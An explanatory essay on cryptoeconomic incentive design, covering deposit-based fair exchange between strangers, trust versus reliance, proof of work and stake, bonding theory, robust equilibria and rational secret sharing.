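# Incentive design in cryptoeconomic mechanisms: when rational actors can be relied on instead of trusted parties

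## What it means to rely on incentives instead of a trusted party

A cryptoeconomic mechanism combines cryptography with rewards and penalties so that following its rules pays better than breaking them. The best-known examples are Bitcoin and Ethereum, networks in which anonymous participants jointly keep a record of who owns what, with no bank or government in charge. Bitcoin came first, in a design that a person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published as *Bitcoin* (2008). Its users don't need to find an honest institution, but they do need honesty to remain profitable for the people who run the system. Researchers in computer science and economics study the conditions under which it does.

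### Two strangers and a file

Suppose a seller has a data file and a buyer will pay 100 coins for it. They have never met, live in different countries and do not expect to deal with each other again. One of them has to go first. If the buyer pays first, the seller can keep the money and send nothing, and if the seller sends the file first, the buyer can refuse to pay. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, named the problem by analogy with the prisoner's dilemma, though here the players move in turn.

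The usual remedy is an intermediary. Both parties send their items to a trustee, who checks each against its description and forwards them only if both pass. *Fair Exchange*, a survey by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner (2003), also describes "optimistic" versions, in which the parties swap directly and call on the trustee only when something goes wrong. Either way, the trustee has to be honest and available when needed. Nakamoto objected mainly to the expense. Intermediaries who can reverse payments have to mediate disputes, which raises the cost of every transaction and makes small casual sales no longer worthwhile.

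The two could instead sign a contract and rely on the courts to enforce it. But a lawsuit is expensive and its outcome uncertain, and Pagnia and colleagues add that in most countries it was unclear what digital proof a court would accept. A threat to sue over a 100-coin file sold across a border is therefore hardly credible. Public ratings of sellers work better for small sums, but the buyer then has to trust whoever keeps them.

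Cryptography alone cannot guarantee that a buyer and a seller exchange payment for a file fairly. Encryption can hide a message and a signature can prove who wrote it, but neither can make anyone send the next message. Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that a third party is needed, and Pagnia and colleagues retell the argument as follows. Suppose a protocol always ends fairly with no third party. It consists of rounds of messages, so there is some round in which the seller first holds enough information to have the payment. The buyer distrusts the seller and will take part in that round only if an earlier round has already delivered the file. But then the buyer could have stopped after the earlier round and kept the file without paying, so the protocol was not fair.

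With deposits, a party that stops partway through an exchange can lose money. In Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's scheme, the seller publishes a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain network and can hold money. The contract contains the price and the file's hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can recompute from the file and that in practice no other file will match. The seller locks a deposit in the contract, and the buyer locks the price plus a deposit. The seller then signs and encrypts the file and sends it directly to the buyer, who either accepts it or complains by submitting what arrived. If the buyer accepts, the contract pays the seller and returns both deposits. If the buyer complains, the contract computes the submission's hash and compares it with the published one. If they differ, the seller loses the deposit and the buyer gets everything back. If they match, the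 buyer loses the deposit and the seller gets the price. If the submission is unreadable, there is no way to tell which party produced it, so the contract destroys both deposits and the payment.

Say the file is worth 120 to the buyer and each deposit is 50. The contract's rules then give these results, with the seller's gain first and the buyer's second:

| The seller sends | Buyer accepts | Buyer complains | Buyer stays silent |
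|---|---|---|---|
| The right file | 100, 20 | 100, −30 | −50, −30 |
| A wrong file, signed | 100, −100 | −50, 0 | −50, −150 |
| An unreadable string | 100, −100 | −50, −150 | −50, −150 |

A buyer who gets the right file does best to accept it, and one who gets a wrong file does best to complain, which costs the seller 50. The seller therefore does better by sending the right file. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari conclude that, for any deposits above zero, honesty on both sides is the only outcome from which neither player would depart at any point in the game.

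The bottom row does not support this. A buyer holding an unreadable string loses 150 by complaining and only 100 by accepting. A buyer who cares only about money therefore accepts, and the seller is paid for a worthless delivery. The proof misses this case because it leaves accepting a bad delivery out of the buyer's possible moves. A deposit deters only cheating that the contract can attribute to someone, so some change to the evidence would probably fix the problem, such as a signature on the outer layer of the message that lets an unreadable delivery count against its sender.

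The scheme also needs a good that a program can check. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) observes that most academic work on replacing the third party has kept to digital goods because a program can determine whether they arrived. Even software can be hard to check. A copy with its own serial number or watermark will not match a published hash, and no formal check covers a promise of "high performance". Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's analysis also assumes that both parties want money, and they say it does not cover someone willing to lose money to hurt the other side.

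Even and Yacobi's result still holds, because the contract takes the trustee's place. The two strangers now depend on whoever runs the contract. On a blockchain, that means many more strangers, and we still need a reason to expect them to behave.

### Trust and reliance

The philosophical distinction between trust and reliance is more useful for describing such systems than the terms enthusiasts often use, such as "trustless" or a shift from trusting people to trusting mathematics. Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, separated trusting people, which means depending on their good will towards you, from merely relying on them, which requires no good will. After somebody has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers who have stopped trusting their fellow shoppers may still rely on those shoppers' fear of the new security guard, and on the shopkeeper's concern for profits to keep poisoners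 out. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed.

The buyer in the deposit scheme relies on the seller in this sense. The buyer predicts that the seller will not throw away 50 coins, without judging the seller's character. If anything, the deposit replaces trust, since beyond a certain point, the more one monitors and constrains people, the less one trusts them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*.

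Critics of Baier's account object that we seem to trust strangers without presuming that they wish us well, and that a confidence trickster depends on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. In a rival account discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Russell Hardin argues that trustworthy people take our interests into account out of self-interest, because they want to keep up the relationship. That would bring trust closer to the incentives that cryptoeconomics uses. But even on Hardin's view, a single sale, secured by deposits, between strangers who will never trade again looks like reliance rather than trust, because they have no relationship to keep up. Here "trust" will mean depending on someone's good will or honesty, and "reliance" will mean predicting conduct from interests.

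Only a seller of good will still sends the file on a day when cheating would bring in ten times the usual sum, so a buyer who relies on incentives needs a penalty that outweighs whatever cheating could bring in. Relying on incentives also still requires some trust. Szabo's *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability* uses the term trust *minimization* for reducing people's vulnerability to one another and to intermediaries, and denies that any institution or technology is fully trustless. On this view, Bitcoin replaces one fully trusted intermediary with a set of partially trusted ones, and most users must also put a good deal of faith in the expert developers who write its software. Oxford Law Faculty's *Blockchain as a Confidence Machine* (2020) instead describes blockchains as meant to produce "confidence" in a system.

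### A ledger without an owner

Signatures solve the easy part of keeping such a record. Each user has a private key, which produces signatures, and a public key, which anybody can use to check them. A signed payment names the recipient and the amount, so nobody can forge it or alter it afterwards. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) lists what can still go wrong if users simply post signed payments to a shared online spreadsheet: Alice can sign away money she does not have, send the same money to two people at about the same time, or delete old entries.

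Double-spending means sending the same money twice. Signatures do not prevent it, because both payments are validly signed. The payee needs to know that the coin has not already been spent, and, as Nakamoto pointed out, nobody can be sure of that without seeing every payment ever made. A central mint can see them all, but then the whole currency depends on the company that runs the mint. Without a mint, everybody has to see every transaction and agree on the order in which they came.

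Participants could reach agreement by voting, but voting is difficult when anyone can join. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, name three difficulties that a closed group does not have: nobody knows in advance who will take part, participants come and go as they like, and one participant can pose as many by using false identities, which computer scientists call sybils. Because of sybils, an open system cannot give one vote to each person, since no one can count the people, or one vote to each internet address, since some people can obtain addresses in bulk. It has to weight votes by something scarce that a participant cannot multiply by inventing names.

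Bitcoin uses a computational system called proof of work. Participants called miners gather pending transactions into a block, add the hash of the previous block, and try one arbitrary string after another until the hash of the whole begins with enough zeros. Budish cites a block from January 2024 whose hash starts with 19 zeros in base 16. A single try has a 1 in 16¹⁹ chance of success, or about 1 in 75 billion trillion, but anyone can verify the result with one computation. The software adjusts the difficulty so that a block appears about every ten minutes. The miner who succeeds first collects transaction fees and new coins, 50 per block at the start and 3.125 since April 2024. Because each block contains the hash of the one before, changing an old transaction means redoing the work for that block and all later ones.

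When two valid chains compete, miners are supposed to extend the longest, meaning the one with the most computation behind it. This rule turns computing power into votes, and miners have a reason to comply because a block reward on an abandoned branch is worthless. To double-spend, an attacker must pay a merchant on the public chain, secretly build a chain without that payment, and overtake the public chain. If the attacker finds the next block with probability *q* and the honest miners with probability *p*, an attacker who is *z* blocks behind eventually catches up with probability (*q*/*p*)^*z* when *q* is smaller than *p*, and with certainty otherwise. Allowing for blocks the attacker may have found while the merchant waited, Nakamoto calculated that keeping the risk below 0.1% requires waiting 5 blocks against an attacker with 10% of the computing power, 24 against 30% and 340 against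 45%. No wait is long enough against an attacker with half or more. Even then, the attacker can only take back their own payments, because spending other people's coins requires those people's keys.

Proof of stake weighs votes by currency instead. Participants called validators lock up coins and vote on blocks in proportion to what they have locked. Ethereum switched to this system in September 2022. One motive for using proof of stake is to save electricity, but it matters for incentive design because the stake is held inside the system. The system's rules can therefore provide for slashing, the confiscation of a deposit after proof of misbehaviour, whereas software cannot confiscate a miner's machines.

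A ledger entry can be any computer instruction, not only a payment such as "Alice sends Bob 10 coins", so the same network that orders payments can also run programs, including the one that held the two strangers' deposits.

### Honest, rational and Byzantine participants

Whether such a mechanism is secure depends on what one assumes about its participants. *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* (Ford and Böhme, 2019) sets out the standard categories. Honest participants always follow the rules. Rational participants may break any rule, but only when doing so increases their expected reward. Byzantine participants may do anything, including losing their own money to disrupt the system.

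Designs that withstand Byzantine behaviour are the safest, but they are hard to build and slow to run. Assuming instead that participants are rational is appealing because it seems to reduce how much honesty a system needs. If dishonest participants want money, perhaps a system can survive even when half or all of its participants are dishonest, provided that cheating is never profitable.

Security covers two properties, safety and liveness. Safety means that something bad never happens; in a ledger, that a confirmed record is never contradicted. Liveness means that something good eventually happens; in a ledger, that new transactions keep being confirmed. A ledger that never confirms anything is safe but useless. Incentives matter especially for liveness. Pagnia and colleagues cite a theoretical result that no automatic mechanism can enforce a liveness property without further assumptions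 about the party who misbehaves. In the file sale, for example, the contract can withhold money from a cheat, but it can't force a silent buyer to respond and can only make silence costly.

### What fault tolerance leaves out

Computer scientists were studying agreement among unreliable machines decades before Bitcoin. Their results typically state how many machines a group needs to stay secure when *f* of them fail, most often 2*f* + 1 or 3*f* + 1. With *n* machines, of which *f* may never reply, the system can wait for only *n* − *f* answers before acting. Any two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* members. If faulty machines only crash, one shared member is enough to prevent contradictory decisions, so *n* must be at least 2*f* + 1. If they can also send false messages, the overlap must contain more than *f* machines so that at least one is working correctly, and *n* must be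 at least 3*f* + 1. This means that fewer than a third of the machines may be faulty in this second way, known as Byzantine. Nakamoto's requirement of an honest majority has the same form, with a limit of one half.

A company that copies a database across its own servers needs little more than such a theorem to judge whether the system is reliable enough. The theorem gives the number of faults the system can survive, and engineers can calculate from the servers' failure rate how often there will be more. Suppose each server is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, and the company will tolerate a failure of the whole system at most 0.0001% of the time. Ten servers can survive three faults, but four or more are down together about 0.0002% of the time, which is too often. Thirteen servers can survive four faults and meet the target comfortably.

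In an open system the theorem still holds, but there is no failure rate to combine with it. Budish and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask how unlikely an attacker is to control more than the critical fraction of the computing power or stake without an economic model of what the attack costs. Unlike a server that fails, an attacker acquires a share on purpose, in order to steal. The company's remedy for failures is to buy more machines, but an attacker can buy more too.

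Budish says Nakamoto made an error by following the earlier literature in treating security as a property that holds whenever the attacker stays below a bound, when it should have been a condition on the attacker's incentives. This seems slightly unfair to Nakamoto, who did consider a greedy attacker with more computing power than all the honest participants combined, and suggested that the attacker "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules" and collect the new coins than to undermine the value of their own wealth. But Nakamoto gives this only one paragraph, with no calculation. Whether playing by the rules is more profitable depends on how much it costs to assemble a majority of the computing power and how much the attacker could steal with it.

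## The argument for deposits and penalties, premise by premise

The argument for protecting a ledger with money at risk combines two older ideas. One is Szabo's complaint, made before Bitcoin existed, about how much it costs to depend on an honest institution. The other is an economic theory of how large a deposit must be to deter a dishonest person from cheating.

### What intermediaries cost

Szabo (2001), in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, argued that a protocol designer who relies on an intermediary to be honest introduces a weakness that somebody must pay to repair. Szabo had helped to build a certificate authority, a company that vouches that a public key belongs to a particular person or website. Early advocates of public-key cryptography had assumed that such companies would exist. In practice, a certificate cost several hundred dollars, while the encryption software added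 only a few dollars to the price of a program. Verisign, the best-known seller, reached a stock-market value in the tens of billions. Szabo attributed the difference to the fact that code costs almost nothing to copy, while a trustworthy institution needs staff and more staff to supervise them.

Szabo also endorses a proposal to replace the verb "trusts" with "is vulnerable to" in descriptions of protocols. But he says that the economy depends on companies such as Visa, and he does not recommend doing without institutions. He advises designers to estimate what each trusted party will cost before designing anything else, and sometimes to accept a small risk instead of paying someone to guard against it. For example, the designers of SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, left a user's first connection open to impostors, and Szabo knew of no case in which anyone had used this gap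 to spy on a user.

National borders make institutions even more expensive. In the later essay on money and blockchains, Szabo describes PayPal and Visa as "call-the-cop" systems because they ultimately depend on investigators, courts and police, whose powers often stop at the border. With Bitcoin, a customer in Africa can pay a supplier in China without either country's institutions having to recognise the other's. Szabo accepts that the network uses computers very wastefully, but argues that the waste is justified because people cost far more than computers and the gap widens every year.

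Nakamoto also complained about payments that a bank can reverse. A merchant whose customers can cancel a payment has to ask them for more information than the sale requires, and still loses some money to fraud. Nakamoto wanted payments that were impractical to reverse, to protect sellers, and said that "routine escrow mechanisms" could protect buyers, but did not say who would hold the money. If a company held it, buyers and sellers would again have to rely on a trusted party.

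Institutions may still be cheaper than incentives overall because, as Budish points out, the same police and courts can deter crime across a whole economy at little extra cost per transaction.

### The deposit inequality

Suppose a participant has locked up a deposit *D* and could gain *G* by cheating. With probability *p*, somebody detects the cheating and the mechanism confiscates the deposit. An honest participant gets the deposit back and gains nothing extra. A cheat who keeps the gain even when caught can expect *G* − *pD*, so honesty pays at least as well when

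*pD* ≥ *G*.

Sometimes the mechanism can also reverse the gain, for instance by returning a stolen payment. The cheat then has *G* only when nobody catches them, and can expect (1 − *p*)*G* − *pD*. Honesty pays at least as well when

*pD* ≥ (1 − *p*)*G*.

With a deposit of $100,000 and a possible gain of $20,000, *p* has to be at least 20,000/100,000, or 20%, if the cheat keeps the gain. If the mechanism reverses the gain, *p* has to be at least 20,000/120,000, or about 17%. If *p* is actually 10%, a cheat who keeps the gain comes out $10,000 ahead on average, even though the deposit is five times the gain.

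For the same gain of $20,000, the smallest sufficient deposit depends on *p* as follows:

| Probability of penalty | Deposit if the cheat keeps the gain | Deposit if the mechanism reverses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20,000 | any amount above zero |
| 50% | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| 20% | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $180,000 |
| 1% | $2,000,000 | $1,980,000 |

Reversing the gain always reduces the necessary deposit by *G*, which is a large share of the deposit when cheating is nearly certain to be caught and a trivial share when it rarely is. In the file sale, any deposit above zero deterred the seller from signing and sending a wrong file because detection was certain and the buyer's refund reversed the seller's gain.

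These formulas assume that participants care only about average results. Someone who dislikes risk needs a smaller deposit to stay honest, and someone who enjoys a gamble needs a larger one. The formulas also assume that honest participants never lose their deposits by mistake. If an honest participant loses the deposit with probability *e*, only the difference between *p* and *e* deters cheating, and the condition for a cheat who keeps the gain becomes (*p* − *e*)*D* ≥ *G*. With *p* at 20% and *e* at 2%, the deposit has to rise from $100,000 to about $111,000. An honest participant would then lose about $2,200 on average and would want to be paid for taking that risk.

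### Bonds before blockchains

Economists had derived the same condition for employees. *Are Efficiency Wages Efficient?* (Dickens, Katz and Lang, 1986) models a worker who gains *v* by shirking and whom the firm catches with probability *p*. To deter shirking, the worker must have posted a bond of at least *v*/*p*, which is *pD* ≥ *G* in different notation. Dismissal can also be a punishment if the job pays better than the alternatives, so the bond and the extra pay over what the worker could earn elsewhere must together reach *v*/*p*. A firm can therefore make up for a small bond with high pay or with closer supervision, which raises *p*.

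Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, had applied this reasoning to officials who might take bribes. In the version in Olken's *Corruption Lecture*, a corrupt officer who gets caught can earn only the wage available elsewhere. To keep the officer honest, the job must pay more than that wage by at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times the bribe, where *p* is the chance of detection. For a $20,000 bribe and a 20% chance of detection, that is $80,000. The government could charge people to enter such a well-paid job, and Becker and Stigler proposed recovering the cost of the high pay through these entrance fees. The fee is in effect a bond that the official earns back through years of good conduct.

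*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) uses the older image of hostages, which trading partners exchange to safeguard their relationship. It distinguishes such commitments, which are reciprocal and support trade, from threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage. The file sale is a commitment in this sense because both parties lock a deposit. Besides acting as a deterrent, a hostage makes up for some of the victim's loss if the victim receives it, whereas a deposit that software destroys compensates nobody.

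If bonds work so well, it is odd that employers hardly ever ask for them. A larger bond costs the firm nothing, while supervision costs money, so the theory recommends an enormous bond and almost no supervision, a policy that economists have summed up as "hang litterers with probability zero". Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, found nothing of the kind in practice. In 1983 about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors. They considered four explanations:

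- Workers may not have the cash. But most have some, and firms do not take even that.
- A firm that holds a large bond has a reason to accuse an innocent worker and keep it. Baseball teams give players' fines to charity, which removes the direct profit, but an employer could still use the threat of forfeiture to extract unpaid work. The economists ask whether their readers would hand them $10,000 on the understanding that they could only give it away.
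- English and American courts refuse to enforce penalties that exceed the actual loss. With a 10% chance of detection, a $20,000 theft calls for a $200,000 bond, and a judge would see a penalty ten times the damage.
- People think such penalties unfair, and honest workers may resent being treated as suspects. Dickens and colleagues suspect that this matters most.

Software removes some of these obstacles. Szabo (1997), in *The Idea of Smart Contracts*, proposed building collateral and bonding clauses into hardware and software to make breach of contract expensive, and called the vending machine a primitive ancestor of smart contracts. A program that confiscates a deposit only on specified evidence lacks an employer's discretion, and if it destroys the money, nobody can collect it by making a false accusation. It can also confiscate ten times the damage without a court's approval. But another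 of Szabo's early essays, *Smart Contracts*, describes legal enforcement as a "reactive" form of security and says that good design can reduce, but not eliminate, the need for it.

Participants still have to raise the money, and they may still object to losing a large sum over an honest mistake. But anonymous networks need deposits more than employers do. Dickens and colleagues observe that shops renting out bicycles or video cassettes ask for deposits partly because they would find it hard to turn away a bad customer later. A blockchain has an extreme version of this problem, since anyone it expels can come back under a new name.

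### Value at loss and who pays for it

Vitalik Buterin, the lead founder of Ethereum, made penalties the basis of its proof-of-stake design. In *A Proof-of-Stake Design Philosophy*, Buterin (2016) argues that miners in proof of work risk losing only their future block rewards, so the network must constantly pay large rewards to attract enough computing power to make an attack inconceivable. An attacker then has to spend only about as much as the defenders do. Paying these rewards resembles using high wages to deter employees from misconduct, leaving aside the possibility that an attack would make the miners' machines worthless.

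Proof of stake resembles asking for a bond. Validators receive a small payment for locking up capital, running their machines and guarding their keys, and they can lose hundreds or thousands of times that amount. In Buterin's phrase, security comes from "putting up economic value-at-loss". A block has *x* dollars of security if validators cannot finalise a conflicting block without losing *x* dollars in penalties under the protocol's rules. At an annual return of 5%, a $100,000 deposit earns about $14 a day, while a proven offence can cost the whole $100,000, or about 7,300 days' earnings.

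The deposit has a cost, though, even if nobody ever cheats. Its owner could have lent or invested the $100,000, and if that would have earned 5% a year, locking it up costs $5,000 a year. Validators won't accept that loss unless someone pays them. Users can pay through transaction fees, or the protocol can issue new coins to validators, which reduces the value of everyone else's. Buterin illustrated the tradeoff between issuance and security by asking whether Ethereum should issue 1% more currency each year so that an attack forcing emergency repairs would cost $50 million, or issue none and have the attack cost $5 million.

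How long a deposit is locked matters as much as its size. In the file sale, the parties might lock 50 coins each for a day, which at 5% a year costs each of them less than a hundredth of a coin. A validator's deposit has to stay locked for as long as the validator has power over the record, and then long enough for evidence of cheating to come out.

Once deposits cost money, it no longer makes sense to demand a very large deposit and rarely check for cheating. In the example where a cheat keeps the gain, raising the probability of a penalty from 20% to 40% halves the necessary deposit to $50,000. This saves $2,500 a year, so the better detection is worth up to $2,500 a year.

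Critics of proof of stake objected that tying up capital is as wasteful as burning electricity. Early Days of Ethereum, a website on the project's history, summarises Buterin's reply that most depositors would have accepted much less than the going rate. If the rate is 5% and the average depositor would have settled for 2%, then $2,000 of the $5,000 a year compensates for a real sacrifice, and the other $3,000 is a transfer to depositors from everyone who pays. This is a good answer to the charge of waste, but users and coin-holders still pay the full $5,000.

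### The six premises

The case for relying on deposits instead of a trusted party has six premises. If all of them hold, participants who care only about money will follow the rules, and nobody needs to know whether they are honest.

1. **Cheating leaves evidence.** It may leave none that a program can use: cryptographic proofs can stop an operator from passing off a wrong answer, but, as Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg (2026) note in *Adversarial Procurement in Blockchains*, nothing stops the operator from turning off the machines and giving no answer.
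2. **The expected loss exceeds the gain.** A deposit that was ample when a contract held $20,000 may be far too small once it holds $2 million.
3. **The mechanism carries out the penalty.** Cheats may sell their stake before anyone notices what they did, which Budish and colleagues prove is possible when there is no limit on how long messages can be delayed.
4. **No coalition or briber can do better.** The validators who are supposed to convict a cheat may be part of the scheme, or an outsider may pay them more than they would lose.
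5. **Nothing outside the mechanism pays for cheating.** Someone who has bet on a fall in the currency's price may profit from an attack even after losing the deposit.
6. **Those who decide bear the loss and act on it.** An exchange may stake coins that belong to its customers, so that its managers make the decisions and the customers lose the money, and a validator who does bear the loss may, as Buterin says, "simply get drunk" and attack the network regardless.

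The premises overlap. Premises 1 and 3 together determine *p*. If evidence comes to light 40% of the time and the penalty follows in half of those cases, *p* is 20%, which is only just enough in the example. Premise 5 is part of premise 2, because *G* includes gains from every source. Separating them is still useful because a designer can usually work out how much a cheat could take from a contract but cannot see what the cheat has bet elsewhere.

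People may also stay honest when a premise is false. Buterin expects moral scruples and the difficulty of coordinating an attack to make real attacks much more expensive than the protocol's penalties imply, but he warns designers not to depend on this. If participants behave well even when the penalty is smaller than the gain from cheating, something other than the deposit is keeping them honest.

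### Intermediaries return

Even if all six premises hold, many users never deal with the mechanism directly. Budish cites 2021 work by Makarov and Schoar, who found that about 75% of Bitcoin transaction volume since 2015 involved cryptocurrency exchanges or similar businesses, excluding spurious transfers such as users moving money between their own addresses. These exchanges are centralised companies, and customers who leave coins with them depend on their honesty much as they would on a bank's. The figure is several years old and covers only transfers on the blockchain. Trades between customers of the same exchange usually change only the company's internal accounts, so including them would raise the share.

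The exchanges have also been the weaker part of the system. When Bitcoin was eight years old, Szabo wrote that almost no money had been lost on the chain itself, but he listed a series of large thefts from the services around it. The best-known failure is Mt. Gox, an exchange that collapsed in 2014 after losing its customers' bitcoins. Szabo warned that any new financial intermediary without the accountants and controls of traditional finance could fail the same way.

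Users who avoid exchanges tend to rely on other companies. Bahrani and colleagues describe how most people send transactions through a wallet program connected to an outside provider, such as Infura, and then check whether the payment went through on a website called a block explorer. Even Ethereum's validators commonly buy ready-made blocks from specialists and rely on third parties called relays to check them. But most of these companies have less power than an exchange because users keep their own private keys. A wallet's provider can refuse to forward a payment, and an explorer can display false information, but neither can spend the user's coins.

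Defenders of cryptocurrency reply that users can still leave. An exchange customer can withdraw coins to a private key, and a wallet user can switch providers or run the network's software at home. Someone making electronic payments in dollars has no comparable way to do without a bank or payment company. The possibility of leaving also limits what an intermediary can charge even the customers who stay.

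Szabo himself planned for intermediaries. Bit gold, a currency he designed before Bitcoin, was to have a secure base layer for large settlements and a second layer, a trusted third party like Visa, for everyday payments. He expected Bitcoin to develop in a similar way, because a network in which every participant checks everything cannot process as many payments as a card company. So the return of intermediaries refutes the claim that blockchains make them unnecessary for most people, but it does not refute the case for incentives.

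The right to leave protects only customers who use it in time. Mt. Gox's customers could withdraw their coins until the exchange stopped allowing it, and by then the coins were gone. The company had locked up no deposit that a program could confiscate on their behalf, so they had to make their claims in a bankruptcy court.

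## What rational participants will do: equilibrium and its stronger forms

Game theory has several precise versions of the claim that participants who care only about money will follow the rules, and some are much stronger than others. A mechanism can satisfy the most common version, Nash equilibrium, and still fail if two participants coordinate.

### Nash equilibrium and dominant strategies

A strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do in every situation the game can reach. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no single player gains by departing from it alone. Write *U*ᵢ for player *i*'s expected payoff, *s*ᵢ for that player's strategy and *s*₋ᵢ for everybody else's. Then *s* is a Nash equilibrium when

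*U*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*s*′ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ)

for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *s*′ᵢ. A strategy is dominant if it satisfies this inequality whatever the others do, so a player who has one doesn't need to predict anybody else's behaviour.

Deposits can make honesty either a dominant strategy or only a Nash equilibrium. With the earlier $100,000 deposit and $20,000 gain, honesty pays when the probability of a penalty is above 20%. If software detects and punishes half of all cheating without anyone's help, honesty is a dominant strategy. But if other validators have to vote for the penalty, its probability might be 50% when they are honest and zero when they are not. Honesty is then the best choice only for someone who expects the others to be honest, so honesty by everyone is at most a Nash equilibrium.

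### Coalitions and malicious players

Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, describes two small games that show what the definition misses. In the pairs game, each player chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, each gets 1. If exactly two players choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. Any other combination pays nobody. In the bargaining game, each player stays at the table or leaves. If all stay, each gets 2, but if anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get nothing. With three players, A, B and C, where "departing" means choosing 1 or leaving the table, the payoffs are:

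| Who departs | Pairs game (A, B, C) | Bargaining game (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
| A | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 2, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

Nobody departing is a Nash equilibrium in both games, since A would lose by departing alone. But in the pairs game, A and B can double their payoffs by departing together, while C loses. In the bargaining game, no group gains by leaving, but if one player leaves, out of malice or because of a broken connection, the others all get nothing.

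Abraham and colleagues proposed stronger definitions in 2006, which Halpern summarises. An equilibrium is *k*-resilient if no coalition of up to *k* players can gain by departing together. It is *t*-immune if players who follow the rules are no worse off when up to *t* others do anything at all. A (*k*,*t*)-robust equilibrium has both properties, and *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) adds that the coalition must be unable to gain no matter what the *t* malicious players do. In the formal version that *Gamu Blue* (2024) uses, take any coalition *C* of up to *k* players and any separate group *T* of up to *t* players. Then for every member *i* of *C*,

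*U*ᵢ(only *T* departs) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*C* and *T* both depart).

A Nash equilibrium is the (1,0) case of (*k*,*t*)-robustness. In the pairs game, everyone playing 0 is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient, because two players can gain by deviating together. In the bargaining game, everyone staying is *k*-resilient for every *k* but not even 1-immune, because a single player who leaves can hurt the others.

Every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one Nash equilibrium if players can randomise, but many have no equilibrium that meets the stronger (*k*,*t*)-robust definition. A trusted mediator can often create one by collecting everyone's information and telling each player what to do. Halpern reports how many players a group needs to replace the mediator by exchanging messages. More than 3*k* + 3*t* players are always enough, so a group guarding against one selfish player and one malicious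 one needs seven. Six are enough if the players know one another's payoffs and can punish anyone who deviates by making everybody worse off. With cryptography and a reliable list of who owns which public key, three can approximate the mediator as closely as they like. When *k* is zero, the general bound is the familiar rule that fewer than a third of the machines may be Byzantine.

These results are stated in numbers of players, which can't be counted in an open network. A person who runs a thousand validators decides what is profitable as one player but votes as a thousand, so *k* and *t* have to stand for shares of stake or computing power.

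### Byzantine, altruistic and rational together

Aiyer and colleagues had combined Byzantine, altruistic and rational participants in one model a year earlier, in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (2005). The altruistic participants are the honest ones, who follow the rules even when doing so is unprofitable. The designer limits the number of Byzantine participants, as in the older theorems, and makes following the rules profitable for the rational ones.

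Suppose ten machines run a protocol that tolerates three Byzantine members. Three are Byzantine, two are altruistic and five belong to rational owners. If following the protocol is in the rational owners' interest, they behave like altruists, so seven machines work correctly and the theorem applies. If it stops being in their interest, eight machines may misbehave and the theorem no longer applies.

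Designers therefore want to know how many altruists they can expect. Halpern cites a study of Gnutella, a file-sharing network on which users gained nothing by sharing and risked lawsuits. Almost 70% of them shared no files, and the top 1% of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. A few generous people were enough for Gnutella because one host can serve thousands of others, but in a vote weighted by stake, a generous person counts for no more than a selfish one with the same deposit. Naderi and Gramoli (2026) use the same three types in *STAKE*, a protocol that pays members of an attacking coalition to betray it. They call it unrealistic to assume that more than two thirds of participants are honest when cheats could steal large sums.

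### Sharing a secret among selfish people

A protocol can work perfectly for honest players and fail completely for rational ones. The standard example comes from Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*. They started from Shamir's secret-sharing scheme, which lets a dealer divide a secret among *n* people so that any *m* of them can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing. The dealer picks a polynomial of degree *m* − 1 whose value at zero is the secret, and gives each person its value at another point. To share the number 7 among three people who must all cooperate, the dealer could choose *f*(*x*) = 7 + 2*x* + *x*² and hand out *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 15 and *f*(3) = 22. Three points determine a quadratic curve, so together the three can work out *f* and find *f*(0) = 7. (Real implementations use modular arithmetic, so that two shares give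 no hint of the secret.)

Now assume that each player wants above all to learn the secret, and would also like as few others as possible to learn it. All three choose at the same moment whether to broadcast their shares, so nobody's choice can influence anybody else's. If the other two send their shares, a player who stays silent recovers the secret and keeps it from them. If either of the others stays silent, the player learns nothing whether or not they send their own share. Silence therefore weakly dominates sending, meaning that it is never worse and is sometimes better. All three players reason the same way, so nobody sends a share.

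Checking for a Nash equilibrium does not always reveal this problem. If any three of five shares are enough and all five people send theirs, one person's silence changes nothing, so everyone sending is a Nash equilibrium. But silence would be better if exactly two others sent their shares. Halpern and Teague therefore asked for an equilibrium that survives deleting every weakly dominated strategy, then every strategy that has become weakly dominated as a result, and so on.

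Adding more rounds does not help if everyone knows when the last one will be. Nobody has a reason to send a share in the last round, since nobody can respond afterwards. Sending one in the second-to-last round therefore cannot win later cooperation either, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. Halpern and Teague proved that no protocol with a known time limit meets their standard. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) restates this as a proof that no such protocol can be a Nash equilibrium, but the five-person case shows that this claim is too strong. Halpern and Teague's theorem also covers fair exchange, and every secret-exchange protocol they could find had a known time limit.

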